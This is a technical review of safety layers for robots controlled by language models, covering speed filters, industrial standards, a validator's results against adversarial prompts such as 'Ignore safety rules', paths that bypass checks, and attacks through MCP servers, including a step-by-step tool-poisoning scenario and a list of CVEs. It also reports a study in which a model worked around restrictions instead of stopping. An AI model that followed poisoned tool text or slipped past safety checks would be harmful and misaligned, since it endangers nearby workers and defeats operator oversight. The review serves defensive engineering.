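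Whether correcting a command is better than blocking it depends on what happens when the robot stops. A wheeled robot that stops in an empty aisle is safe, while a walking robot that loses power in mid-step may fall on someone. After a correction, the planner may continue as if the robot had executed the original command. If the filter cuts 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s, the bin arrives late, and if a worker stands in the aisle for ten minutes, it doesn't arrive at all. Liang proposes measuring the difference between the requested and executed commands, here 0.3 m/s, and reporting it to the planner so that it can learn which commands the robot can execute.

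### Proposals for the boundary with the motors

ROS developers have no agreed way to test whether such a limit works. A post on the Open Robotics forum, titled *Proposal*, suggests a common contract for the point at which commands reach the motors. The contract would be a machine-readable file that sets limits on speed, acceleration and force, has separate modes for development and field use, and defines what a stop involves. The poster is building a small device that would sit between the computer and the motors and enforce the contract. Conformance tests would send the device malformed and random messages and record whether it froze and how long it took to respond. According to the post, the tests wouldn't make a robot safe, but they would let other people check a manufacturer's claim that its limits work.

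The poster also asked whether the check belongs in the motor driver, in a wrapper around the ROS controllers, or outside ROS. A separate device on the only cable to the motors is best placed to check every command (complete mediation), because ROS programs can't bypass it. But it has less information, and would need its own sensors to enforce a minimum distance from people.

The only person to reply in detail suggests three tests. The first sends commands by a second route, because in the replier's experience most real failures come from commands that bypass a check rather than from a weak check. The second kills the supervising process and confirms that the robot then will not move. The third runs the system at full load, since a limit that holds at 10 messages a second may not hold at 200. The replier also asks for the violation rate without any stress, as a baseline.

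In a second forum post, *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, Julio describes xZane, working software that compares each action a model proposes with limits the integrator has declared for the device. A separate layer watches live sensor readings and can stop the device on its own, and neither the model nor the rest of xZane can override it. The device's certified emergency stop remains in place beneath xZane. Julio has run xZane with four or five language models on a wheeled robot, a television and a robot vacuum cleaner.

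One developer replied that rewording an instruction had moved a robot's learned policy outside its safe limits in 44 of 50 paired tests, even though the instructions looked harmless. Julio answered that xZane never reads the instruction and checks only the resulting action. This works well for limits that someone has declared, but it doesn't catch a wrong action that stays within them.

The same developer asked for the false alarm rate and reported that their own safety test went off in about 4% of harmless runs. At that rate, a robot making 100 trips a day would stop needlessly about four times. Julio expects false alarms in the sensor layer to come from identifiable causes such as dust or glare, but offered to share figures only in private. Both posts remain proposals until other people test the designs on their own robots.

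### Safety-rated stops and speed limits

A barrier filter usually runs as ordinary software, so it stops working if its computer crashes. Industrial robots therefore also have safety-rated functions, such as stops and speed limits, that the manufacturer must show to be reliable. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this tradition in *From bits to atoms* as preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults.

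ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, sets out which protections a robot and its workplace need. Its current edition, from 2025, includes most of the guidance from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on robots that work beside people. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, while a protective stop starts automatically, for example when someone opens a gate. When a worker programs a robot from inside its fence, a speed limit normally holds the tool to 250 mm/s. Driverless warehouse trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, which requires reliable detection of people.

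For robots that share a space with people, one method is to monitor the distance and stop the robot before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 adds up how far the person and the robot can each move before the robot is at rest. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it assumes 1.6 m/s in the robot's direction. For an arm that moves at 0.8 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then stops within 0.4 seconds over 0.16 m, the distance is

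$$1.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.16 = 1.04\ \text{m},$$

plus allowances for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches past the sensor. Unlike the barrier condition, this calculation never requires the robot to retreat. It accepts that a person may walk up to the robot, as long as the robot has stopped by then.

ISO 13849 defines five performance levels, from a to e, for how reliable such a function has to be. At level d, a common requirement for robot stops, the function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers typically reach this level with two independent channels, so that a single fault can't disable the stop, and with regular self-tests. They calculate the failure rate from data on the parts and from how the channels check each other.

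None of these methods suits a language model. It has no table of failure rates and no complete specification that a reviewer could check its behaviour against. Its answers can change with small differences in wording, and it takes seconds to respond, while the arm described above needs a response within 0.1 seconds. Testing alone can't provide the missing evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours, an engineer would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That would take one robot 342 years, and the test would have to restart with each new version of the model. A model can still ask for a stop or a lower speed, because a mistaken request only delays the work, but manufacturers don't normally let it decide that a stop is unnecessary.

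From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will require an outside body to assess safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A model whose parameters stay fixed after release may fall outside that wording, but its manufacturer would still have to show that the safety function works.

### Limits without meaning

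These checks measure distance, speed and force, but they don't account for what the objects around the robot are. A robot that carries an open pot of boiling water past a child at 0.3 m/s may satisfy every barrier. A rule against this needs a description of the scene, as in RoboGuard. Limits in a device driver, as in the Model Hardware Standard, have the same shortcoming.

Supporters reply that the check near the motors provides minimum protection by limiting the physical damage a bad plan can do, while other checks deal with the plan's purpose. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft with a monitor at every level. Separate monitors check the allocation of tasks, the waypoints, and the commands for following them, and the innermost monitor keeps the aircraft stable. A mistake in the task monitor doesn't weaken the innermost one.

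This reply is convincing for collisions and excessive speed, the hazards that the floor measures. It is weaker when the right limit depends on what the robot is holding. A minimum distance of 0.5 m may be enough when the gripper is empty but far too little when it holds a knife. Engineers could set the limit for the most dangerous object the robot might carry, but the robot would then always move slowly to guard against a rare case.

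A compromise is to let the planner's side tighten a limit but never loosen it. Suppose the robot picks up a knife 1.5 m from a person. A language model recognises the knife and raises the minimum distance from 0.5 m to 1.5 m, so $h$ falls from 1.0 m to zero and the robot may not move any closer. If the model mistakes the knife for a spoon, the minimum stays at 0.5 m, which is less safe than it should be but is the same limit the robot would have had without the model.

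## How much safety can depend on the planning model

One argument against elaborate checks is that language models keep improving. A stronger model makes fewer unsafe requests, so the check has less to catch, while its false alarms and delays are as disruptive as before. The opposing argument is that nobody can verify a language model the way engineers verify a brake, and that an operator can swap one model for another in minutes. ROSClaw provides some of the most direct evidence on this question because it compares how often four models triggered the same check.

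### The contract between model and robot

ROSClaw adds robot tools to OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents on a choice of models. Cardenas and colleagues describe the boundary between model and robot as a contract with four parts:

$$\mathcal{C} = \langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{L} \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{A}$ is a registry of eight tools and their schemas, for jobs such as publishing a message, starting an action or taking a picture.
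- $\mathcal{O}$ is an observation normaliser, which puts sensor data into a standard form. If a model can't read images, a second model describes each camera frame to it as structured text.
- $\mathcal{V}$ is the validator, which allows or blocks each call.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the audit log.

Before any tool runs, OpenClaw hands the proposed call to the validator through a hook, a point in a program where other code can step in. The log stores the observation, the call, the decision, the reason and the outcome. Suppose the warehouse robot ran under ROSClaw with a limit of 1.0 m/s, and a worker told it to hurry. The log might contain these entries:

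```text
Step  Nearest obstacle  Proposed call               Decision  Reason            Outcome
1     0.6 m ahead       /cmd_vel, forward 1.4 m/s   BLOCK     Limit is 1.0 m/s  none
2     0.6 m ahead       /cmd_vel, forward 1.0 m/s   ALLOW     none              Robot drives
```

Cardenas and colleagues list three properties, or invariants, that the contract enforces. Bounded actuation means that every velocity command that passes through ROSClaw stays within the limits on forward speed and turning rate. Interface invariance means that every model receives the same tools, context and rules for a given robot state, which allows fair comparisons between models. Auditability means that the log records each call before the validator acts on it, so blocked attempts are included.

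The ROSClaw paper doesn't present its invariants as formal safety certificates, and bounded actuation covers only direct velocity commands. When the model sends a destination to Nav2 instead, ROSClaw checks that the model is allowed to use Nav2 and logs the goal, but Nav2 chooses the speeds.

An allowlist blocks some obvious ways for the model to get around safety checks. ROSClaw automatically discovers the robot's topics, services and actions and lists them in the model's prompt, but the model may use only those on the allowlist. In the experiments with a wheeled robot, the allowlist covered velocity commands, Nav2 destinations and sensor readings, so the model could not call services or change parameters. Without the allowlist, the model could have bypassed the speed limit by publishing to another command topic.

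A separate command, `/estop`, halts the robot whatever the agent is doing. Cardenas and colleagues' code page shows it among the messages a user can send from a chat app. A stop sent that way depends on the chat service and the network, so the robot still needs a stop button wired to its motors.

### How often each model ran into the limits

The group tested safety with a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot3 and ten adversarial prompts, such as "Ignore safety rules" and "Go as fast as you can". Each model received each prompt ten times. The last column of the table gives the median size of the speed requests that exceeded a limit, as a multiple of that limit.

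| Model | Prompts with at least one blocked action | 95% confidence interval | Blocked actions per 100 prompts | Median overspeed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 4.7–16.4% | 18 | 1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 8.4–22.2% | 32 | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 22.5–40.9% | 78 | 1.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 33.5–53.0% | 121 | 1.57 |

Newer models have replaced all four, so these rates are weak evidence about the models an operator would choose today. Cardenas and colleagues present the rates as an illustration of the method. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could also be due to chance.

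The results only partly support the idea that more capable models are safer. Llama 4 performed worst on ordinary tasks and was blocked most often. But Gemini completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as GPT-5.2 (79% compared with 82%) and was blocked on more than three times as many adversarial prompts. An operator who compared those two models only on ordinary tasks would have learned little about how they respond to adversarial prompts.

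The rates also depended on the robot. In a smaller test with 50 prompts per model, GPT-5.2 was blocked on 12% of prompts with a four-legged robot and 14% with a humanoid, while Llama 4 was blocked on 48% and 54%. These robots have more functions, such as gait modes and arm services, so there are more ways to break the rules. A model's block rate on a simple robot is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a more complicated one.

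Switching models in ROSClaw requires changing one setting and took the group less than two minutes. If an operator replaced GPT-5.2 with Llama 4 to save money, the share of adversarial prompts that led to a blocked action would rise from 9% to 43%, but the speed limit would stay the same. This is a good reason to keep the limit outside the model, even when the best model rarely needs it.

### Telling the model its limits

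The validator blocks some requests because the model doesn't know the limits. If a user asks for maximum speed, for example, the model has to guess and may guess too high. Cardenas and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 by showing the model the numerical limits in some runs and hiding them in others, while the validator enforced the same limits throughout. They ran the test on both ROSClaw and ROSA, an older open-source framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that also connects language models to ROS.

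| Framework | Limits shown to the model | Ordinary tasks completed | Adversarial prompts with a block | Blocked actions per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | Yes | 84.0% | 9% | 18 |
| ROSClaw | No | 82.5% | 12% | 27 |
| ROSA | Yes | 75.5% | 14% | 34 |
| ROSA | No | 73.0% | 22% | 52 |

Showing the limits reduced the share of prompts with a block from 22% to 14% in ROSA and from 12% to 9% in ROSClaw. Cardenas and colleagues say this confirms that visible limits affect safety behaviour, but the data are too weak to confirm it. Each percentage comes from only 100 adversarial runs, and if the runs are independent, neither drop is statistically significant. In ROSA, the researchers also told the model which interfaces it was allowed to use, so the larger drop there may not be due to the limits alone. Still, the share fell in both frameworks, as expected, and adding two numbers to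 a prompt takes almost no effort.

Visible limits could also help an attacker who controls the model, because the attacker would learn exactly how fast the robot may go. This shouldn't matter much if the limit is set properly, since the robot must be safe even when it drives at the limit all day.

*LEASH* (2026) goes further and gives the planner the whole safety policy, which three separate gates also use. The first reviews the task, the second reviews each action, and the third reviews critical moments such as opening the gripper. But the policy is a prompt that models at the gates have to interpret, so an ambiguous rule could mislead the planner and the gates in the same way.

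Models don't always adjust after a command is rejected. In ROSClaw, 19% of the failures on ordinary tasks were loops in which a model kept resending a blocked command unchanged. The share was 4% for Claude and 31% for Llama 4. In the adversarial test, GPT-5.2's 18 blocked actions came from 9 prompts and Llama 4's 121 came from 43, so a prompt that drew any blocks drew two or three on average.

ROSClaw had no automatic way to end such a loop. Its designers plan a maximum number of retries, after which the system would fall back to another action or stop the robot. The pouring robot's trials showed that a strict ban on retries would be a mistake. A better rule would end the task when the model repeats the same rejected call, and allow a few more attempts when it changes the call.

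### Why the interception rate had to be 100%

Cardenas and colleagues report that the validator intercepted every out-of-policy action. However, they counted a prompt as an out-of-policy attempt only if the log contained at least one block. The interception rate is therefore

$$\frac{\text{attempts that the validator blocked}}{\text{attempts counted}} = \frac{N_{\text{blocked}}}{N_{\text{blocked}}} = 100\%,$$

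however good or bad the validator is. If it had missed every command on half of the prompts that drew a forbidden request, those prompts wouldn't have counted as attempts, and the rate would still be 100%.

For speed limits, the claim is probably true anyway. Comparing two numbers is easy to get right, and anyone with the log can search it for allowed commands above the limit. The larger problem is that the figure can't account for harmful actions within the limits. In the second entry of the example log, the robot drives at 1.0 m/s towards an obstacle 0.6 m away. It gets there in 0.6 seconds, less than half the models' average turn time, and the log records an ordinary permitted call. ROSClaw's optional guard blocks forward motion only within 0.35 m of an obstacle, so it would allow this call too. Cardenas and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding collisions requires other layers.

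Suppose 100 prompts lead to 20 dangerous commands, of which 9 exceed the speed limit and 11 are within it but aimed at people. The validator blocks the 9 fast commands and reports that it intercepted everything, although it stopped only 45% of the dangerous commands.

This way of counting also affects how the models compare. Half of Gemini's overspeed requests were at most 1.44 times the limit. If the operator raised both limits by 50%, the validator would allow at least those requests, and Gemini would look considerably safer even though the model was the same.

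A fairer test would judge the robot's behaviour independently of the validator's decisions. The group already did something similar for open-ended commands such as "Do a little dance": two raters scored videos and logs of each run without knowing which model was in control. Raters could score the adversarial runs for danger in the same way to show what share of dangerous actions the validator stopped.

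A better model would probably help most with unsafe actions that stay within the limits. ROSClaw's validator has no rule against driving at a shelf at a permitted speed, so safety there depends on the model's judgement and the robot's other software. A model that doesn't respond to "hurry" by driving at the shelf makes the robot safer, but ROSClaw's count of blocked actions wouldn't show the improvement. A check on the whole plan could catch some of these cases, though many such checks also rely on a language model.

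### Complete mediation

All of ROSClaw's results concern calls that reach its validator. According to its code page, the ROSClaw plugin sits between OpenClaw and rosbridge. If another program connects to rosbridge directly, the plugin can't check that program's commands.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the principle of complete mediation to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *Proof-Carrying Contracts* adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act outside it. It defines the agent as the model, the code that drives the model and any process that either starts. By this definition, a script that the model wrote earlier is still part of the agent when it runs, as are the code files in the Model Hardware Standard.

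Even a small gap can matter more than the quality of the check. Suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of dangerous commands take an unchecked path, and that the check misses a fraction $q$ of the rest. The share that reaches the motors is

$$\beta + (1 - \beta)\,q.$$

With $\beta = 5\%$ and $q = 1\%$, this is 5.95%. A perfect check would reduce it only to 5%, but closing the other path would reduce it to 1%.

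*CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes a system of signed permits for AI agents' actions, includes a test of this kind. The researchers added a direct path around their checks, and the forbidden effect occurred even though every permit mechanism on the normal path still worked.

### What a model can do with a robot's own software

Until recently, an unchecked path was hard for a model to use, because connecting to an unfamiliar robot takes some skill. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls, one team with access to Claude and the other without. When tested without human help, Claude Opus 4.1, then the company's best model, got stuck working out how to connect to the robot.

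In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to move on to the next task. The model wrote code to read the camera and the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. It also wrote a program for steering the dog by hand, which the researcher confirmed worked.

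Both human teams had completed four of the tasks, the team without Claude in 361 minutes and the team with Claude in 181. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as much as the team with Claude, and much of it worked on the first try.

The model failed to fetch the ball. It could move the dog behind the ball and into position to knock it back, but it controlled the push poorly. After some practice, people controlling the dog by hand succeeded by watching how the ball drifted and adjusting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also programmed the dog to fetch on its own, and Ilie and colleagues thought it very likely that then-current models could do the same with more time and supporting software. They didn't test low-level control, such as developing a new way for the legs to move.

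For a verification layer, the agent's success in connecting to the robot matters more than its failure to fetch the ball. An agent that can run code on a computer connected to a robot may not need the tools engineers prepared for it, because it can write its own within minutes, so an undocumented or awkward interface no longer offers much protection. The failure to fetch the ball isn't reassuring either, because driving a robot into someone takes much less precision than nudging a ball across a room.

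Opus 4.7 didn't bypass anything in this experiment. The researchers asked it to connect to the robot, and a person approved its commands. The results therefore show what a model can do, but not whether it would bypass a check that blocked it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping, though none involved robots.

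Human approval also provides less protection when the model writes programs. A person who approves the command that starts a program is approving every movement the program will make, including movements that depend on sensor readings the program hasn't taken yet.

A more capable model may send fewer forbidden requests through the checked tools, but it is also better at finding and using a path that avoids those tools. If an engineer upgrades the model and changes nothing else, the new model may be able to use a gap that the old one couldn't.

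### Closing the other paths

On the warehouse robot, an engineer would have to deal with at least these paths around a check in the MCP server:

| Path around the check | What closes it |
|---|---|
| A script connects directly to rosbridge | A firewall that admits only the verification layer |
| Another ROS 2 program publishes to `/cmd_vel` | Authentication of every program that may publish there |
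| A script uses the manufacturer's software kit | A separate network, or limits in the robot's own controller |
| The agent changes the limits themselves | Settings that the agent can read but not write |

*TAMPAgent* (2026) shows how to do this for an agent that writes its own scripts to operate a mobile robot arm. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on a computer, and firewall rules stop it from reaching the robot, the cameras or the planning software directly. The only local service it can reach is a gateway, which accepts 77 kinds of request on the real robot and refuses everything else. The agent's scripts have to use the gateway too.

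The software generates this allowlist and the agent's documentation from the same registry, so the agent never reads about a function that the gateway will refuse. When no evaluation is running, the gateway blocks every request that would change the robot's state, except a request to stop.

This design deals with the paths, but the model can still make many mistakes using the 77 permitted requests, so each one needs suitable limits on its values. The container also stays connected to the public internet because the model runs elsewhere. If the robot's manufacturer offered control through a cloud service, an engineer would have to block that route as well.

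The second path in the table is open by default. *RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on robots controlled by language models, reports that ROS 2 doesn't secure its topics in its standard configuration. The SROS2 security extension adds authentication and encryption, which prevent unauthorised programs from publishing. In the warehouse, an engineer could then reserve `/cmd_vel` for the component that enforces the speed limit, so commands from any other program wouldn't reach the wheels.

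A check in the operating system can cover code that runs inside a permitted tool. *AgentBouncer* (2026) does this for agents that write software. A program opens a file or a network connection by sending the operating system a request, called a system call, and AgentBouncer examines each request before the system carries it out. On a robot's computer, the same method could block a script's attempt to connect to the motor controller.

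AgentBouncer would be less useful for judging a permitted connection, because it would have to work out a speed from the raw data passing through. It also asks a language model to decide about requests that its prepared rules don't cover, so part of the protection again depends on a model. For a robot with a short list of permitted connections, an engineer could refuse all other connections instead.

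*PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software system for robot agents, keeps the robot's built-in safeguards as the innermost and most authoritative of its safety layers, because engineers can overlook a path by which commands reach the robot. These safeguards also apply to a script that uses the manufacturer's software kit, unless the kit has a command for switching them off.

An engineer can use a capable model to look for the remaining paths that the check doesn't cover. The engineer runs the robot in simulation, or raises it on a stand so that its wheels turn freely, then disables every approved movement tool and asks the model to drive the robot forward by any means it can find. If the wheels turn, the model has found such a path.

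## How the Model Context Protocol exposes a robot to attack

A model can get around a robot's safety check by writing its own scripts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) opens other ways around it, because it brings text and software from outside parties into the loop that controls the robot. Changing the comment that describes a function doesn't affect what an ordinary program does, but in MCP the model reads each tool's description to decide what to call and with which values. As Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCP-DPT*, an attacker who controls a description can therefore influence the model before any tool runs.

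An operator may write the robot's own server, but strangers write most of the others. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 16,000 servers were publicly available by August 2025. Community developers had written the vast majority, and the sites that listed these servers had no robust process for reviewing them.

### Six kinds of attack

Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by malicious servers into 12 classes, according to which part of the server carries the attack. The table below lists the attacks that matter most for a robot, grouped by the kind of trust they violate. It also includes flaws in non-malicious software.

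| Attack | Trust it breaks | Possible effect in the warehouse | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | The model relies on a description that a stranger wrote | The robot takes the bin to the wrong bay | Review descriptions before the model reads them |
| Change after approval | The operator relies on an earlier review | A server that worked well for months starts to redirect deliveries | Fix the version, and review every change |
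| Look-alike tool | The model relies on a name | A request to stop goes to a false server | Tie each tool to a known server |
| False result | The model relies on a tool's answer | The model plans a trip through a blocked aisle | Confirm facts with the robot's own sensors |
| Excessive permissions | The operator relies on the developer's set-up instructions | The server sends its own commands to the wheels | Isolate the server from the robot's network |
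| Flaw in an MCP library | Everyone relies on shared code | A stranger runs commands on the host's computer | Update the library, and isolate the computer |

Tool poisoning works even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because the host gives the model the descriptions of every available tool. The description of a harmless-looking tool can therefore affect how the robot moves.

Operators can easily miss a change made to a server after they approve it. Most hosts launch every registered server at startup without asking again, and the developer's set-up instructions may include an option that fetches the newest version each time. The operator may then run code they have not reviewed. A digital signature on the tool definitions would reveal tampering by an outsider, but a malicious developer could still sign a harmful update.

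Zhao and colleagues give the example of a fake look-alike server with "official" in its name, which a model may prefer to a payment company's real server. On a robot, the worst case is probably a fake stop tool. The model would call it, receive a reply that the robot had stopped, and continue its task while the robot kept driving. A host can refuse to load two tools with the same name, but tools with similar names would still load. This is another reason to have a stop button wired to the motors.

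A false result can mislead a planner without containing any instruction. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, distinguishes between the integrity of instructions and the integrity of facts. If a tool reports that aisle 2 is clear when it is blocked, a planner can follow the worker's instruction and still produce a bad plan. A filter that checks for suspicious commands would miss the false report because it contains no command.

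Excessive permissions do the most damage when the server runs on the operator's own computer. Zhao and colleagues show that set-up instructions can give a server access to the computer's entire file system, and many users would copy them without understanding what they allow. A malicious server's start-up code also runs as soon as the host launches the server. If that computer can reach rosbridge, the code may be able to drive the robot before the model calls any tool.

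Software can scan servers for these attacks, but the scanners Zhao and colleagues tested missed many. Of the 120 malicious servers they generated, ten for each class of attack, mcp-scan caught four, all with poisoned descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the code, caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only four of the ten with poisoned descriptions and two of the ten with harmful tool results. Each of its scans took about ten minutes and cost around $0.50. Because mcp-scan has to launch a server to examine it, an operator should run the scanner on a computer that isn't connected to the robot.

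### How one server can steer another

Suppose the host in the warehouse connects to two servers. One is the honest robot server, which offers `navigate_to`. The other comes from an outside developer and looks up stock levels, and an attacker controls it. An attack could then proceed as follows:

1. The host requests a list of tools from each server and puts both lists into the model's context.
2. The description of the stock tool includes text that resembles a site rule about where bins go.
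3. A worker tells the robot to take the bin to bay 3.
4. The model follows the false rule and calls `navigate_to` with the coordinates of bay 4.
5. The robot server converts the call into a goal for Nav2, and the robot drives to bay 4.

Everything except the stock server works as its designers intended. MCP keeps the server connections separate, but the model reads text from all the servers together. The robot server receives a well-formed call from its usual client, and nothing in the call shows where the destination came from. The log of tool calls omits the stock server because the model never called it. An investigator would need a log that also stores the descriptions the model had read.

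The attacker could get the same outcome with a false result. If the worker says only "put this bin where it belongs", the model has to query the stock server for the destination, and the server can return bay 4.

A host that connects to only one server can't have this problem between servers. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, examined 341 client applications and found that 80.9% connected to only one server at a time. The other 65 could connect to several. This count weights all applications equally, regardless of how many people use them. Claude Desktop, a popular one, connects to several servers, so the share of users at risk could be much higher than 19%.

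The simplest protection for the warehouse is to give the robot its own host with no outside servers. If the robot needs stock data, a separate program can look up the destination and pass on only a bay number from a fixed list. That keeps the attacker's text away from the model that drives the robot. The attacker could still send the wrong bay number, but couldn't change the speed or call other tools.

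### What the three kinds of check would stop

The three kinds of check respond differently depending on what the attacker changes. The table applies when the interface check runs in the robot server, the plan check has an accurate map, and the controller measures its distance from people with its own sensors.

| Attack | Tool interface | Whole plan | Controller and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of 8.0 m/s instead of 0.8 | Blocks the call | Catches it only if a rule covers speed | Holds the robot to its limit |
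| Bay 4 instead of bay 3 | Allows it | Allows it unless a rule forbids bay 4 | Allows it |
| A stop in aisle 2, where a worker is standing | Allows it | Blocks the plan | Slows or stops the robot near the worker |
| A false stop tool | Never receives the request | Has no reason to object to a stop | Keeps its limits, but the robot drives on |
| Commands sent directly to rosbridge | Never receives them | Never receives them | Enforces its limits if no path avoids it |

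The controller gives the broadest protection against injury, but none of the three is likely to stop the delivery to the wrong bay, because bay 4 exists and is safe to drive to.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) suggest a further check for such cases, which compares each tool call with the user's request before the call runs. For a `navigate_to` call, software would have to work out that the coordinates belong to bay 4. The narrower `go_to_bay` call contains the bay's name, which a few lines of code could compare with the "bay 3" in the worker's instruction. The comparison works only if the worker names a destination, so it wouldn't help with "put this bin where it belongs".

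Text that misleads the planner can also mislead a plan check. An engineer who adds outside MCP servers to a system like RoboGuard should keep the servers' descriptions, as well as the user's prompt, away from the model that writes the safety rules.

### Flaws in MCP software

Some attacks exploit ordinary programming faults in the software that carries MCP messages, and don't involve the model. Public databases assign many of these faults a CVE number and a severity score out of 10.

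*OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (CVE Program, 2025) is the official record of a flaw in mcp-remote, an adapter that hosts use to connect to servers elsewhere on a network. If someone used versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 to connect to a malicious server, the server could run commands on that person's computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The record dates from 9 July 2025 and links to a patch. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment the same day, which listed no known exploitation.

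On a robot, such a flaw could let an attacker bypass every check at the tool interface, because the attacker's commands run on the host's computer, which may reach rosbridge or the manufacturer's software kit. A firewall between that computer and the robot would limit the damage even if nobody knew about the flaw yet.

CVE-2026-25536, a flaw in the official TypeScript SDK for building MCP servers and clients, could expose data even without an attacker. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities that draws on the official record, versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 could leak one client's response data to another. Version 1.26.0 fixes the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.1.

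GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) traces part of the problem to request identifiers. Suppose two hosts in the warehouse, each controlling one robot, share a server program and have both just sent a request with the identifier 7. The server can mix up the responses. The first host may then receive "arrived at bay 3" while its own robot is still moving, and tell that robot to release the bin. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) adds that concurrent requests could also share authentication data, so one host's command might run with the other's permissions.

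The fault was most common on servers that keep no session between requests. The July 2026 revision of MCP has made such servers the norm, so developers who adopt it have another reason to check which version of the library they use. The server can also use the gripper and wheel sensors to confirm that the robot has stopped before it releases anything.

Attackers can also get in through web browsers. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414*, from the US government's vulnerability database, reports that the TypeScript SDK before version 1.24.0 left one protection for local servers off by default. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-66414*, this allowed a malicious website, in limited circumstances, to call tools on a server running without authentication on the visitor's computer. OSV's *GHSA-89xv-2j6f-qhc8* describes a related flaw from March 2026 in the Go SDK, also with a score of 7.1.

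If an engineer ran the robot's server on a laptop and opened a malicious web page, that page might be able to call `navigate_to`. Accepting connections only from the same computer, as the lawnmower project recommends for rosbridge, isn't enough to prevent this, because the browser runs on that computer too. The server should require authentication even for local connections. Alternatively, the host can exchange messages with the server directly instead of over a network connection, a setup that the TypeScript flaw doesn't affect.

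The same library has another flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-0621*. A specially crafted address could make software built with versions up to 1.25.1 stop responding. If this happened to the robot's server during the drive to bay 3, Nav2 would continue towards its goal, and the model could no longer cancel the trip. A controller that halts the robot when regular contact with the server is lost would deal with this, whether the cause was an attack or a crash.

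A corrected library protects a server only after someone installs it. Guo and colleagues found that 21.9% of the 8,060 servers they examined had received no update for more than a year. These servers may still contain flaws that the libraries' developers have already fixed.

### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

MCPTox measures tool poisoning with 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,348 test cases, each with a harmless user request and one poisoned tool. They placed the poisoned tool's description in the model's prompt beside those of the server's real tools, sent the request and recorded the model's tool calls. An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The table shows the average success rate for each kind of attack and describes an equivalent attack in the warehouse.

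| What the poisoned description causes | Average success | Equivalent in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the poisoned tool, and the model makes an unrelated call | 36.7% | A question about stock makes the robot drive off |
| The user asks for something else, and the model adds an unrelated call | 26.7% | The robot opens its gripper before it sets off |
| The model makes the right call with a changed value | 46.7% | The robot goes to bay 4 instead of bay 3 |

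The most successful attack is also the one a robot's safety checks are least likely to detect. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is hard for models to detect because the call still matches the user's intent and only one value differs.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time. Success rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 34.3%. It explicitly refused more often than any other model, but in less than 3% of cases.

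Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their data support this for reasoning, since turning it on raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. The effect of model size is less clear. With reasoning on, the rate was lower for Qwen3-14b (27.1%) but higher for Qwen3-32b (58.5%).

MCPTox tests the model in a standard set-up, so it can't measure how much an attack's success depends on the host. Zhao and colleagues ran their malicious servers on ten combinations of host and model, with 15 trials for each attack. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average, and harmful tool results succeeded in every trial. Several other attacks also reached 100%, but some of these only required the host to run the server's code, so their success is little evidence about the models.

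Poisoned descriptions never worked on GPT-4o in Cursor, a code editor, but always worked on it in a simple host with a one-line system prompt. Giving the simple host Cursor's system prompt cut the success rate from 100% to 6.7%. The other models in Cursor had the same protection but still followed the poisoned description in nearly every trial, so an operator can't assume that a prompt that protects one model will protect its replacement.

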